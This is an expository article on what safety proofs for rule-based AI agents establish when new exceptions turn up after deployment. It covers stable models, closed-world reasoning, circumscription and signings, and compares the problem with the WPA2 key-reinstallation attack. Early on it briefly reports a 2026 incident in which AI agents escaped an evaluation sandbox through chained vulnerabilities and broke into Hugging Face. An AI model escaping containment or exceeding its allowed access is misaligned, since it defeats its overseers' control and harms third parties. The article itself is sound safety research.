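# Safety proofs and exceptions discovered after deployment

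## What does it mean to prove a system safe relative to a set of rules?

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system never produces some bad outcome, whatever inputs it receives. Its premises are written descriptions of what the system does and what counts as harm. For an AI agent working under a policy, such as one that handles a company's files, both descriptions consist largely of general rules with exceptions ("send a file when someone asks for it, unless it is confidential"). People write most of these rules before the system is deployed. Later, someone finds a case that should have been listed as an exception but wasn't. Even if the proof contains no mistake, it is no longer obvious what it establishes about the system.

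To prove a system safe is to prove a *safety property*, a statement that some bad outcome never occurs in any run of the system. No number of good runs can confirm such a statement, because a single bad run later would refute it. Kang and Kim (2026) illustrate this in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* with a July 2026 incident in which agents built on an unreleased OpenAI research model left an isolated evaluation environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents got out by chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities.

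Only a proof covers all the runs at once, and every proof is a derivation in some formal system, from fixed premises by fixed steps. Kang and Kim require the formal system to be consistent, because an inconsistent one proves every statement. They also say people must fix the system before choosing the statement to prove, since otherwise anyone could add whatever premises the proof needs. This second condition is harder to meet when the set of rules keeps growing after deployment. One response is to include the exact version of the rules in the theorem, which makes it a *versioned guarantee*.

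### Rules and what follows from them

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. An AI agent sends files on request and must never leak one. Version 0 of its rules has three lines:

```
send(f)     if  requested(f) and not blocked(f).
blocked(f)  if  confidential(f).
leak(f)     if  send(f) and confidential(f).
```

The letter f stands for any file. In each *rule*, the part before "if" is the head and the part after it is the body. Anyone who accepts the body must accept the head. A *fact* is a rule with no body, such as requested(menu). Facts about a particular day's requests and labels are input facts, which come from outside. In version 0, they take only the forms requested(f) and confidential(f).

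The *rule base* is the written set of rules and exceptions from which we derive the system's permitted actions and their harms. An *exception* is a case where a general rule does not hold or should not be applied. Version 0 already contains one, since the agent sends every requested file except blocked files. The philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes exceptions from counterexamples in *The Exception Proves the Rule*. A flat generalization, such as "every requested file goes out", can only have counterexamples, and a single one refutes it. A *defeasible* rule is one that people can keep while granting exceptions to it.

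The "not" in the first line is *default negation*. It means that one cannot derive blocked(f) from the rules and facts, which is weaker than saying that blocked(f) is false. The difference matters when information is missing. If the file salaries has no label, then confidential(salaries) is not among the facts, one cannot derive blocked(salaries), and the agent sends the file to whoever asks. Treating the missing label as a "no" is an instance of the *closed-world assumption* that whatever one cannot derive from the rule base is false.

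Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, traces how the reading of "not" in logic programs changed in the work of Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz. In their 1988 paper, a statement p was false if it was absent from the conclusions. By 1991 they had added a separate sign for "p is false" and kept "not p" for cases where p is not known to be true.

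It remains to say which conclusions the rules support. A *model* of a rule base, in the logician's sense, is a set of statements that satisfies every rule: whenever the body of a rule holds in the set, the head is in the set too. (Engineers also call a simplified formal description of a real system a model, and in that sense the three lines above are a model of the agent.) Satisfying the rules is not enough, because a set can do so and still contain statements that nothing supports. Take these input facts: requested(budget), requested(menu) and confidential(budget). Two candidate sets of conclusions both satisfy all three rules:

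- Set A adds blocked(budget) and send(menu).
- Set B adds blocked(budget) and blocked(menu).

Set B is odd because no rule gives a reason to block the menu. Gelfond and Lifschitz's definition of a *stable model* excludes it. We test a candidate set by deleting every rule whose "not" condition fails in that set, removing the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, and working out what follows from the simplified rules. The candidate is stable if the result is exactly the same set.

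For set A, the sending rule for the budget disappears, the one for the menu shrinks to "send(menu) if requested(menu)", and the simplified rules produce set A again. For set B, both sending rules disappear, and the simplified rules produce the input facts plus blocked(budget), but not blocked(menu), so set B fails. Lierler quotes an informal version of the idea from a textbook by Gelfond and Kahl: "Believe nothing you are not forced to believe."

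### The proof for version 0

The theorem is that for every set of input facts of the two permitted forms, and for every file f, no stable model of version 0 contains leak(f).

The proof relies on the fact that every statement in a stable model is the head of some rule whose body holds in that model. Slota and Leite (2017), in *Exception-Based Knowledge Updates*, call models with this property *supported*.

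1. Take any permitted set of input facts and any stable model of the rules together with those facts. Suppose, for contradiction, that the model contains leak(f) for some file f.
2. Some rule must support leak(f). Only the third rule has leak in its head, so its body holds: the model contains send(f) and confidential(f).
3. Some rule must support send(f). Only the first rule has send in its head, so the model contains requested(f) and does not contain blocked(f).
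4. The model contains confidential(f), by step 2, and it satisfies the second rule. So it contains blocked(f).
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no stable model contains leak(f).

The proof depends on the restriction on input facts. If an outside component could insert send(budget) directly as a fact, step 3 would fail, because send(budget) could then hold without the first rule.

There is also a small loose end: a statement about every stable model would be empty if there were none. In version 0 there is always exactly one, because the conclusions can come in a fixed order, first blocked, then send, then leak, with no rule looping back. And since no rule mentions more than one file, four rows show everything that can happen to a file:

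| requested(f) | confidential(f) | blocked(f) | send(f) | leak(f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | no | no |

In a case this small, testing every input would work as well as a proof. When the inputs have no fixed bound, as with ordinary programs, testing them all is impossible.

The theorem is also silent on whether the agent is any use. An agent with no sending rule at all would satisfy it.

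### What a computer can check

For a rule base of realistic size, people would not want to trust a proof checked only by a human reader. A *machine-checked proof* is written in a formal language so that a program can verify every step. Lean is a widely used language for such proofs, and its kernel is the part that verifies them.

The largest recent example comes from pure mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things that the community confirmed before certifying it:

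- The formal statement is the right one. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had reproduced this.
- The theorem that the code proves is that statement and not some near relative. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers confirmed this, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

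Even this proof rests on premises. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Computers largely handled the last three items, but the first required people, and it is the one that causes trouble for safety proofs. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a verified program that learns simple automata, with parts of the program and its proofs written by an AI coding agent. Lean's kernel checks all the proofs, so the human reviewer's job is to check that the theorems express the intended properties.

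A similar gap appears in *PerMIT* (2026), a set of Lean-checked theorems about the stored memory of AI agents. *PerMIT* argues in writing that the formal model in Lean matches the system as the paper defines it, but no computer checks this. The work in Lean did lead to corrections in three places in the specification, though those faults showed up inside the formal work. A kernel given version 0 would accept the five-step proof whether or not the third rule was a good account of what a leak is.

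### Three places where an exception can land

The proof for version 0 connects three things that are easy to confuse: a description of harm (the rule for leak), the system's own rules, which the agent follows (the rules for send and blocked), and the property the company wants ("no leak").

*Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, published by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson in 1997, gave software engineers names for roughly this division. As the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines their terms, a *requirement* expresses what the customer desires, a *domain assumption* describes the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it, and a *specification* is something that engineers can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement. The property is a requirement, and the rules for send and blocked are a specification. The rule for leak fits "domain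 assumption" only loosely, because it is partly a description of the world (a confidential file that goes out exposes its contents) and partly a decision about what to call harm.

An exception that turns up after deployment can land in any of the three.

Some exceptions concern the description of harm. For example, a file with no confidential label turns out to contain customers' home addresses. Everyone had assumed that unlabelled files were harmless to send, but this one isn't. The company adds a rule to the description, "leak(f) if send(f) and personal(f)". The agent's behaviour doesn't change, but some of it now counts as a leak.

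Someone can add an exception to the system's own rules. For example, if an outside auditor has a right to see confidential files, the rule that blocks the agent from sending them might get an exception for files that the auditor requests. The agent then starts sending files that it used to hold back, but the description of harm stays the same.

An exception can change the property to be proved. When a court orders the company to hand over a confidential file, sending it is still a leak because it exposes the contents, but the property the company wants is now "no leak except under a court order".

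The company has some choice over where the exception shows up. If only the blocking rule contains the auditor's exception, leak(f) follows for every confidential file that the auditor requests. The company could also write a matching exception into the rule for leak, and then leak(f) would not follow for those files. But "no leak" would then rule out less than it did before, although its wording is the same. Kang and Kim make the general point that a safety proof does not remove risk completely but moves it elsewhere, and one place it can go is a written specification that doesn't capture what people meant.

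### Why exceptions arrive late

*Circumscription* (1980), by the computer scientist John McCarthy, explains why thinking harder about the rules when writing them would not have been enough. The rule that one can cross a river in a rowboat, for example, holds only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

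The section titled *Missionaries and Cannibals* illustrates the difficulty with an "inventive dunce" who is given the old puzzle of getting six people across a river in a two-person boat. The dunce proposes walking to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, the dunce proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When shown the intended solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak, then that a sea monster might swallow it.

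McCarthy's remedy was to state the rule as "a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it" and then to conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. "Not blocked(f)" in version 0 works in much the same way. In a puzzle, by convention, nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions and what common sense adds, so McCarthy held that one may treat the conjecture as a rule of inference, whereas somebody who met those six people on a real river bank would treat it as a hypothesis. The proof for version 0 is correct under the puzzle's convention, but the agent works in the real world, where the conjecture is only a hypothesis.

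Lawyers had met the same difficulty earlier. According to Loui (1995), *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced "defeasible" as a technical term in a paper on responsibility and rights. In one of Hart's examples, which Holton quotes, someone has promised to visit a friend, but keeping the promise would mean neglecting a person who is dangerously ill. The promise gives way, but Hart writes that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," so there is still a rule that people should keep promises, even though nobody could list all its exceptions.

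Holton adds that the problem is not vagueness. The promise may be perfectly clear and still not bind. Similarly, the label "confidential" could be perfectly precise and the auditor would still have a right to the file. Completing the "unless" clause in general terms doesn't help either. If the exceptions have no end, they can't all be listed, and "unless there is reason not to" is trivial. Holton proposes that each argument include the premise that no further relevant rule or fact overrides it. That premise has real content and can be false.

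In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gives two reasons why lawmakers cannot settle everything in advance. The first is ignorance of fact, since they cannot know every combination of circumstances the future will bring. The second is indeterminacy of aim. People who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet matters more than driving a car there, but not whether it matters more than a child's electric toy car, because that question never came up. In the agent's case, the home addresses look like ignorance of fact and the court order like indeterminacy of aim. More careful research before deployment might have found the addresses, but it is harder to see how research alone could have found the company's view on court orders if the company had not yet formed one.

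Hart also describes a world in which late exceptions would not arise. It would have a finite number of features, and people would know every combination of them, so they could provide for each combination in advance. The four-row table above is such a world, with two features. All three late exceptions came from features that are not in the table.

Schauer (2011), however, argues in *On the Open Texture of Law* that Hart and his followers were mistaken to think legal rules necessarily defeasible. Holton is also cautious, at least about morality, because the grounds for doubting that exceptionless moral rules exist are inductive: people have proposed many such rules, and others have found exceptions to them. Hart himself thought that fields differ, and that the rule against killing has few exceptions, which people can state fairly simply. These views don't support the claim that every rule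 base is bound to meet a new exception. The case for expecting new exceptions in an agent's rule base rests on experience with agents.

That experience points the same way so far. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that revises the formal rules of AI agents during deployment. One of its sample rules is close to version 0. It refuses to send data when the data's sensitivity is "confidential" and the recipient is external. The rules describe each action by eight fields, including recipient, purpose and authorization, with values from a finite vocabulary. This is much richer than two features. Even so, *VEPA* starts from the observation that people rarely specify safety and security policies completely before deployment, because agents later encounter requirements specific to each application, users who change their behaviour, and attacks nobody has seen before.

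## Why can one new exception undo a proof that contained no mistake?

In mathematics, learning something new never invalidates an old proof. If a statement q follows from a set of premises A, it also follows from any larger set B that contains A. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. McCarthy explains that a proof from A is a list of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier sentences in the list. Every premise in A is also in B, so the same list is a proof from B.

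With default negation, by contrast, adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Such reasoning is called *nonmonotonic*. Given only the fact requested(menu), version 0 of the file-sending rules lets us derive send(menu) because we cannot derive blocked(menu). If we add the fact confidential(menu), send(menu) no longer follows, even though we have not withdrawn any premise. In McCarthy's river puzzle, telling the solver that there is a bridge a mile upstream likewise removes the conclusion that the boat is the only way across, though it contradicts nothing in the text.

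This is useful for an agent that has to act before it knows everything, but awkward for a safety proof, because people want to keep the conclusion "no leak". It also isn't obvious how to reach a negative conclusion like that one, because the rules in version 0 only give conditions for something being true.

### Where "no leak" comes from

The proof also relies on an unstated premise, the closed-world assumption. Reiter stated it for databases in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977 report; published as a book chapter in 1978) and limited it to positive statements about particular objects. His example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, one concludes that the flight doesn't connect them.

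A smaller example shows what the assumption adds. A database has four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C), and four facts about who teaches whom. Teachers a and b teach student B. The natural answer to "Who does not teach B?" is c and d, but ordinary logic returns nobody, because a missing entry leaves the matter unknown. To get the natural answer in ordinary logic, someone would have to enter the negative facts too, and there are eight of those but only four positive ones. In larger databases, negative facts usually outnumber positive ones by much more.

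Leaving out the "no" entries requires assuming, in Reiter's words, that "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If people didn't know whether teacher a teaches student C, they couldn't omit the entry, because everyone would read the omission as a "no". Reiter thought that most applications warrant the assumption. This seems right for an airline timetable, since the airline both decides which flights exist and writes the list. But a company that lists the ways a file can do harm doesn't decide what belongs on the list.

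Reiter also showed that the assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose a database contains only the sentence "a has property P or b has property P". Neither half can be proved, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the database. Version 0 has the same problem if we read its "not" as ordinary negation. The sending rule is then equivalent to "if requested(f), then send(f) or blocked(f)". If requested(menu) is the only input fact, we can prove neither send(menu) nor blocked(menu). The assumption therefore makes both false, which violates the rule.

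Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent *Horn* database, where each sentence, written as a list of alternatives, has at most one positive alternative. The rules for blocked and leak have this form, but the sending rule has two positive alternatives, send and blocked, so version 0 needs a more careful closed-world assumption.

### From "if" to "if and only if"

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) studies programs that infer "not P" when every possible proof of P fails. It justifies the inference on the grounds that people who write down rules for P normally mean them as a full definition of P. The *completion* of a rule base makes this explicit. For a statement such as leak(f), the completion takes all the rules that have it as their head, joins their bodies with "or", and replaces "if" with "if and only if". A statement that heads no rule becomes false, as *Computational Intelligence*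 (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998) points out.

For Horn rules, Clark showed that whatever a program refutes by running out of possible proofs is also false according to the program's completion. Jaffar and colleagues proved the converse in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (1983).

The completion of version 0 looks almost the same as the original:

```
send(f)     if and only if  requested(f) and not blocked(f).
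blocked(f)  if and only if  confidential(f).
leak(f)     if and only if  send(f) and confidential(f).
```

The "not" here is ordinary negation. The theorem covers every set of permitted input facts, so it leaves the predicates "requested" and "confidential" open. For a particular day, one would also complete them, for example as "confidential(f) if and only if f is the budget".

The last line of the completion has two halves. "Leak(f) if send(f) and confidential(f)" is the rule that the company wrote. "Leak(f) *only* if send(f) and confidential(f)" is new, and nobody at the company wrote it. **Step 2 of the five-step proof relies on this "only if" half.** That step went from leak(f) to the body of the only rule that has leak in its head. (Step 3 does the same with send.)

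With the completion written out, the proof shrinks to two substitutions:

```
leak(f)  iff  send(f) and confidential(f)
         iff  requested(f) and not blocked(f) and confidential(f)
         iff  requested(f) and not confidential(f) and confidential(f)
```

The last line is a contradiction, so leak(f) is false for every file.

Completion and the stable-model test from the previous section can give different results, but only when rules loop back on themselves. For example, the rule "p if p" completes to "p if and only if p", which allows p to be true, whereas the stable-model test rules p out because nothing supports it. Version 0 has no loops, so both methods give the same result for it.

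### Assuming as few abnormal cases as possible

McCarthy reached a similar result from another direction. *Circumscription* is the conjecture that the objects one can show to have a property P, given certain facts, are all the objects that have it. To state it exactly, let A(P) stand for everything that the facts require of P. Circumscribing P adds the following principle for every property Q that one can express:

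> If A(Q) holds, and everything that has Q also has P, then everything that has P also has Q.

No smaller collection of objects would satisfy the facts. Suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, and let Q be the property of being A, B or C. Q satisfies the facts, and everything with Q is a block, so every block is A, B or C. If someone then adds the fact that D is a block, that conclusion no longer follows.

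Circumscription copes better than Reiter's rule with "or". From "A is a block or B is a block", it yields that A is the only block or B is the only block, with no contradiction. Applied to leak in the third rule of version 0, with send and confidential held fixed, it gives the same "only if" half as Clark's completion. (Let Q be "send(f) and confidential(f)".)

McCarthy used circumscription mostly to minimise abnormality in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986). TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) gives the standard example, in which all birds that are not abnormal fly and Tweety is a bird. Ordinary logic can't prove that Tweety flies, because Tweety could be abnormal. Circumscription treats objects as abnormal only if there is definite information that they are, so it concludes that Tweety flies.

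The 1980 definition compares only situations that agree on everything except the property being minimised. If Tweety doesn't fly in one of them, Tweety doesn't fly in the others either, so Tweety has to be abnormal in all of them and minimising can't remove the abnormality. The later version therefore lets other properties, such as flying, vary while it minimises abnormality.

The company's reasoning about unlabelled files has the same structure as the bird example. It would be written as the rule "harmless(f) if not confidential(f) and not abnormal(f)". As long as nobody has reported an abnormal unlabelled file, circumscription lets us conclude that there are none, but outside a puzzle that conclusion is only a hypothesis.

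### Version 1: passwords in unlabelled files

Suppose that some weeks after deployment, someone at the company opens a file of setup notes and finds a password in it. The file has no confidential label, and the agent has been sending it to anyone who asked. Version 1 of the rule base keeps the three old rules and adds a fourth:

```
leak(f)     if  send(f) and credential(f).
```

Input facts may now also take the form credential(f), which means that f contains a password. Since two rules now have leak in their heads, its completion changes:

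```
leak(f)  iff  send(f) and (confidential(f) or credential(f))
         iff  requested(f) and not confidential(f) and credential(f)
```

The second line comes from the same substitutions as before. This time they don't end in a contradiction. With three input properties there are eight combinations, and exactly one leaks:

| requested(f) | confidential(f) | credential(f) | send(f) | leak(f), version 0 | leak(f), version 1 |
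| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | no | **yes** |
| yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The send column is the same under both versions because version 1 doesn't change the agent's rules. The agent sent the setup notes before the discovery, and under version 1 it would send them again. It withholds a password file that also has a confidential label, but only because of the label.

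The five-step proof fails at step 4 when rerun on version 1. Step 1 still supposes a leak. In step 2, two rules can now support leak(f). If the old rule supports it, the rest of the proof still holds. If the new rule supports it, the model contains send(f) and credential(f), and step 3 still gives requested(f) and not blocked(f). But step 4 needs confidential(f), which isn't available in this case. The sixth row of the table is a counterexample of exactly this kind.

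The proof failed because the list of rules for leak was incomplete. The "not" in the sending rule is where version 0 is visibly nonmonotonic, but it didn't cause the failure, since the new rule contains no "not" and took effect without anyone changing the sending rule. Any proof that a harm never occurs can fail in the same way if people describe the harm with "if" rules, because the proof then depends on having listed all of them.

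### The theorem was true and the description was false

The old theorem is still correct. It concerns version 0, a fixed text of three lines, and nothing anyone learns about passwords can change which stable models that text has. Although the rule base is nonmonotonic, the theorem about it belongs to ordinary mathematics, which is monotonic, so new information can't invalidate it.

The false claim was that sending one of the company's actual files does harm only if the file has a confidential label. This claim came from the "only if" half of version 0's rule for leak, and it had no proof. If the setup notes already contained the password on the day of deployment, the claim was false then, and the discovery only changed what people knew.

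When the company told its customers it had proved that the agent never leaks a file, it was asserting both the theorem and the claim about the world. A customer who hears about the password may conclude that the proof was faulty and ask for a second check, which would find nothing wrong. It would be more useful to ask who wrote the rules for "leak", what they looked at when they wrote them, and which files the agent has already sent. A log that records only violations of version 0 will be empty, because all of those past runs complied with version 0.

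### Why not leave the world open?

We could choose not to assume that the list is complete. Under the *open-world assumption*, whatever we can neither prove nor refute stays unknown. Ordinary logic treats a database this way, and its conclusions are monotonic, so no rule added later can remove them. For example, blocked(budget) follows from confidential(budget) and the second rule of version 0, and it still follows whatever facts or rules we add.

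However, "no leak" does not follow from the rules of version 0 if we read them in ordinary logic, without completing them. The rules have a model in which leak(menu) is true although nobody requested the menu, because no rule excludes leaks from other causes. Deleting the sending rule doesn't change this, so we couldn't even prove that an agent with no rule for sending anything is safe.

artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption* has a parallel case from a university database that records courses and enrolments. Without assuming that the records are complete, one can't define an empty course, because there is always a model in which every course has a student.

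Writing down the negative facts would make up the difference only if people already knew every harmful kind of content, which is the knowledge they lacked. Someone would also have to certify that each file contains no password, no home address, no unannounced merger and so on, which would be a lot of work.

An easier option is to write the "only if" halves of the rules for leak and send as separate premises. The proof is then valid in ordinary logic. If the agent sent an unlabelled password file, that would contradict the premise about leak, whereas under the closed-world assumption the new rule removes the conclusion without contradicting anything. Writing the premises down doesn't make them any more likely to be true, but it lets a reviewer find them and ask whether anyone believes them.

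### A correct proof and a broken protocol

Something very similar happened with WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi connections at the time. WPA2 has two main parts. In the *handshake*, a device and an access point, such as a home router, confirm each other's identity and agree on a fresh secret key. An encryption protocol then protects the traffic by combining the key with a number, called a *nonce*, that changes with every message. The same nonce must never be used twice with the same key, because an attacker may then be able to read the messages.

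The handshake and the encryption in IEEE 802.11i both had security proofs. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) proved each section of the protocol correct separately. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), they showed that, under various assumptions, the handshake produces a strong, secret key even when an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Others had proved that the encryption is highly secure as long as nonces never repeat. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that for more than a decade nobody found an attack other than guessing the password.

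Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key reset the nonce counter, so the device reused old nonces with the same key, and the encryption no longer protected the data.

The handshake theorems still hold despite this attack, because the key stays secret throughout and the attacker can't impersonate either side during the handshake. But the model behind those proofs did not include key installation, so nobody could have used it to examine what happens when a device installs a key twice. The encryption theorems also still hold, because they apply only when nonces don't repeat. No one had proved that nonces wouldn't repeat once the handshake and the encryption were connected. Cryptography Engineering said that the 2005 proof "seems to be correct" and attributed the failure to people having studied the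 two parts closely only in isolation.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, explain that formal models of protocols have traditionally assumed perfect cryptography, in which an attacker can decrypt a message only if they have the right key. A repeated nonce gives the attacker another way to read messages, much as the password rule gives files another way to leak. The cases differ in that the WPA2 models also omitted an event in the system itself (installing a key), whereas version 0 described the agent's behaviour correctly and omitted only a kind of harm.

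*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* raises the question of whether such attacks succeed because the implementation violated a required security property or because the required properties were insufficient. For key reinstallation, the problem was mostly insufficient properties. The weakness was in the standard, so a device that followed it correctly was probably vulnerable, although some implementations had additional faults that made matters worse.

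Cryptography Engineering gives two reasons why nobody included key installation earlier. The number of cases grows exponentially as one connects more parts, and the standard was hard for outside researchers to obtain and had no formal description of the handshake's states. Cremers and colleagues suspect that researchers were also put off because several mechanisms share nonces and counters. Some of these mechanisms look irrelevant to security, including a power-saving sleep mode that turned out to be a source of vulnerabilities.

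The first repairs were also unreliable. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures supported only by informal arguments, and the IEEE, the body responsible for the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's.

Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to show the 2017 attacks. It covers the handshake, the encryption, the sleep mode and their interactions, and it allows the attacker to exploit repeated nonces. They analysed it with Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols. Without countermeasures, the model reproduces the known attacks, which is good evidence that it includes what earlier models left out. They proved that, with certain later countermeasures in place, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. The proofs concern the protocol's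 design, so they don't cover a device whose software departs from it.

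## Which proved properties survive a new exception without a new proof?

Version 1 of the file-sending rules counts a sent password as a leak but does nothing to stop the agent from sending it. The obvious repair is to block files that contain passwords. Version 2 does this with one more rule:

```
blocked(f)  if  credential(f).
```

We don't need to go back to the proof to see that this rule can't cause a leak. It can only add blocked files. The sending rule requires "not blocked(f)", so blocking more files can't cause more sends, and both rules for leak require send(f), so it can't cause more leaks either. If the company had added the rule to version 0, for which "no leak" was already a theorem, the theorem would still have held. Version 1 leaks in one of its eight input combinations, so the argument covers only the other seven. Someone still has to check the eighth, a requested file with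 a password and no confidential label. Version 2 blocks that file, so nothing leaks.

This argument doesn't depend on the body of the new rule, so it would also work for a block on home addresses or unannounced mergers. It holds even if the rule isn't sensible. For example, the rule "blocked(f) if requested(f)" can't cause a leak, but it stops the agent from sending anything.

A new exception can therefore break promises about delivery. Suppose the company had also promised that the agent delivers every requested file that has no confidential label. Versions 0 and 1 satisfy that promise, but version 2 breaks it by not delivering the setup notes.

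The auditor's exception works in the opposite direction. Version 3 keeps all of version 2 except the block on confidential files, which it replaces with a weaker one:

```
blocked(f)  if  confidential(f) and not to_auditor(f).
```

The new input fact to_auditor(f) means that the request for f comes from the outside auditor. With four input properties there are 16 combinations. In eight of them nobody requested the file, so the agent sends nothing. These are the other eight:

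| confidential(f) | credential(f) | to_auditor(f) | blocked(f) | send(f) | leak(f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | **yes** |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

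So 1 of the 16 combinations leaks, the one in which the auditor requests a confidential file that has no password, and "no leak" does not hold for version 3.

### Reading the direction off the rules

The argument for version 2 relies only on whether each dependency is positive or negative. Leak depends positively on send, and send depends negatively on blocked, so more blocks mean fewer leaks. In version 3, leak depends on to_auditor through two "not"s, which cancel out, so a new to_auditor fact can add a leak.

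Kunen introduced a general form of this bookkeeping, called a *signing*, in 1989. A signing gives every predicate a plus or a minus, so that the head of each rule has the same sign as the predicates that appear without negation in its body and the opposite sign to those that appear under "not". A program that has a signing is a *signed program*. *On Signings and the Well-Founded Semantics* (Maher, 2021) describes a way to search for a signing, which gives some predicate a sign, follows the dependencies from it, and fails if any predicate would need both signs. This takes time linear in the size of the program.

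If we give leak a plus, then send gets a plus and blocked gets a minus. But confidential would need a minus because it supports blocked, and a plus because it supports leak, so the test fails. The signs conflict because a new confidential label both blocks a file and makes sending it harmful. Maher's version of the definition avoids this conflict by leaving some predicates unsigned. These form a *floor* and may depend only on each other. If we put the input predicates in the floor, versions 0 to 3 all pass.

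For a rule base without loops, the consequence is easy to prove. Hold the input facts fixed and add a rule for a minus predicate. Then work upwards through the predicates, starting with those that depend only on inputs. At each step, minus predicates can only gain members and plus predicates can only lose them, because every plain condition preserves the direction and every "not" reverses it. Adding a rule for a plus predicate has the opposite effect. (Turner published a monotonicity theorem for a wider class of programs in 1993.)

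For the file-sending rules, this gives the following:

| Change to the rules | "No leak" | "Requested files get delivered" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a rule for blocked | survives | needs checking |
| Remove or narrow a rule for blocked | needs checking | survives |
| Add a rule for send | needs checking | survives |
| Remove or narrow a rule for send | survives | needs checking |
| Add a rule for leak | needs checking | survives |

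"Needs checking" means only that the signs don't show whether the property still holds. For example, removing a rule for `blocked` does no harm if another rule blocks the same files.

An exception that looks harmless can form a loop with the existing rules and leave a proved property true only in an empty sense. Suppose someone wants the agent to send each file at most once and adds the rule "blocked(f) if send(f)". If anyone then requests an ordinary file such as the menu, the rules have no stable model, because sending the menu blocks it, the block prevents the sending, and without the sending nothing supports the block. "No leak" then holds for every file that day, not just the menu, but only because there is no stable model in which a leak could occur.

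The signing test would catch this rule, because the rule requires blocked and send to have the same sign. A theorem by Fages, which Turner recalls in *Order-Consistent Programs are Cautiously Monotonic*, guarantees at least one stable model for *order-consistent* programs. For finite programs, order-consistent means that no statement depends on itself through an odd number of "not"s. Every signed program is order-consistent, and so are versions 0 to 3.

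Some formalisms give exceptions their own type of rule. In defeasible logic, which *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues, 2020) adapts to very large data sets, a *defeater* can prevent a conclusion but never support one. Whether adding a defeater is safe depends on which conclusion it prevents. The auditor's exception also only prevents a conclusion, blocked(f), and as a result the agent sends the file.

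### Layers, definitions and rewritten rules

We can also reuse a proof when the exception doesn't affect the part of the rule base that the proof is about. Turner calls a set of statements a *splitting set* if, whenever it contains the head of a rule, it also contains everything else in that rule. We can then work out the rules inside the set first and use the results to simplify the rest. Every stable model of the whole program contains a stable model of the rules inside the set, so anything we have proved about all stable models of those rules still holds after we add a rule whose head is outside the set.

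In version 0, the statements about requested, confidential, blocked and send form a splitting set, and leak is in the layer above it. Version 1 added a rule for leak and the input predicate credential, which we can also put in the set. A proof that the agent sends exactly those requested files that have no confidential label therefore carried over to version 1, but the proof of "no leak" did not. Harm usually depends on what the system does, so the rules for harm tend to be in the top layer, where splitting helps least.

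A *conservative extension* adds new vocabulary to a theory without making anything new provable in the old vocabulary. For example, the company could define sensitive(f) as "confidential(f) or credential(f)". As long as no existing rule uses the new word, every old theorem still holds and nothing new can be proved about leak or send. *Extending Classical Logic with Inductive Definitions* makes a related distinction for a logic that contains definitions. Adding a new definition or axiom never removes a conclusion, but adding a new case to an existing definition can. The password rule was a new case in the definition of leak. I expect most late exceptions to be like that, because people usually discover them as unforeseen cases of a word they already use.

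*Strong equivalence* concerns rewriting existing rules. *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs* (2023) defines three increasingly strict conditions. Two programs are equivalent if they have the same stable models, *uniformly equivalent* if they still do whatever facts we add to both, and strongly equivalent if they still do whatever rules we add to both. Only strong equivalence lets engineers replace one part of a rule base with another without having to recheck the replacement when they later add an exception.

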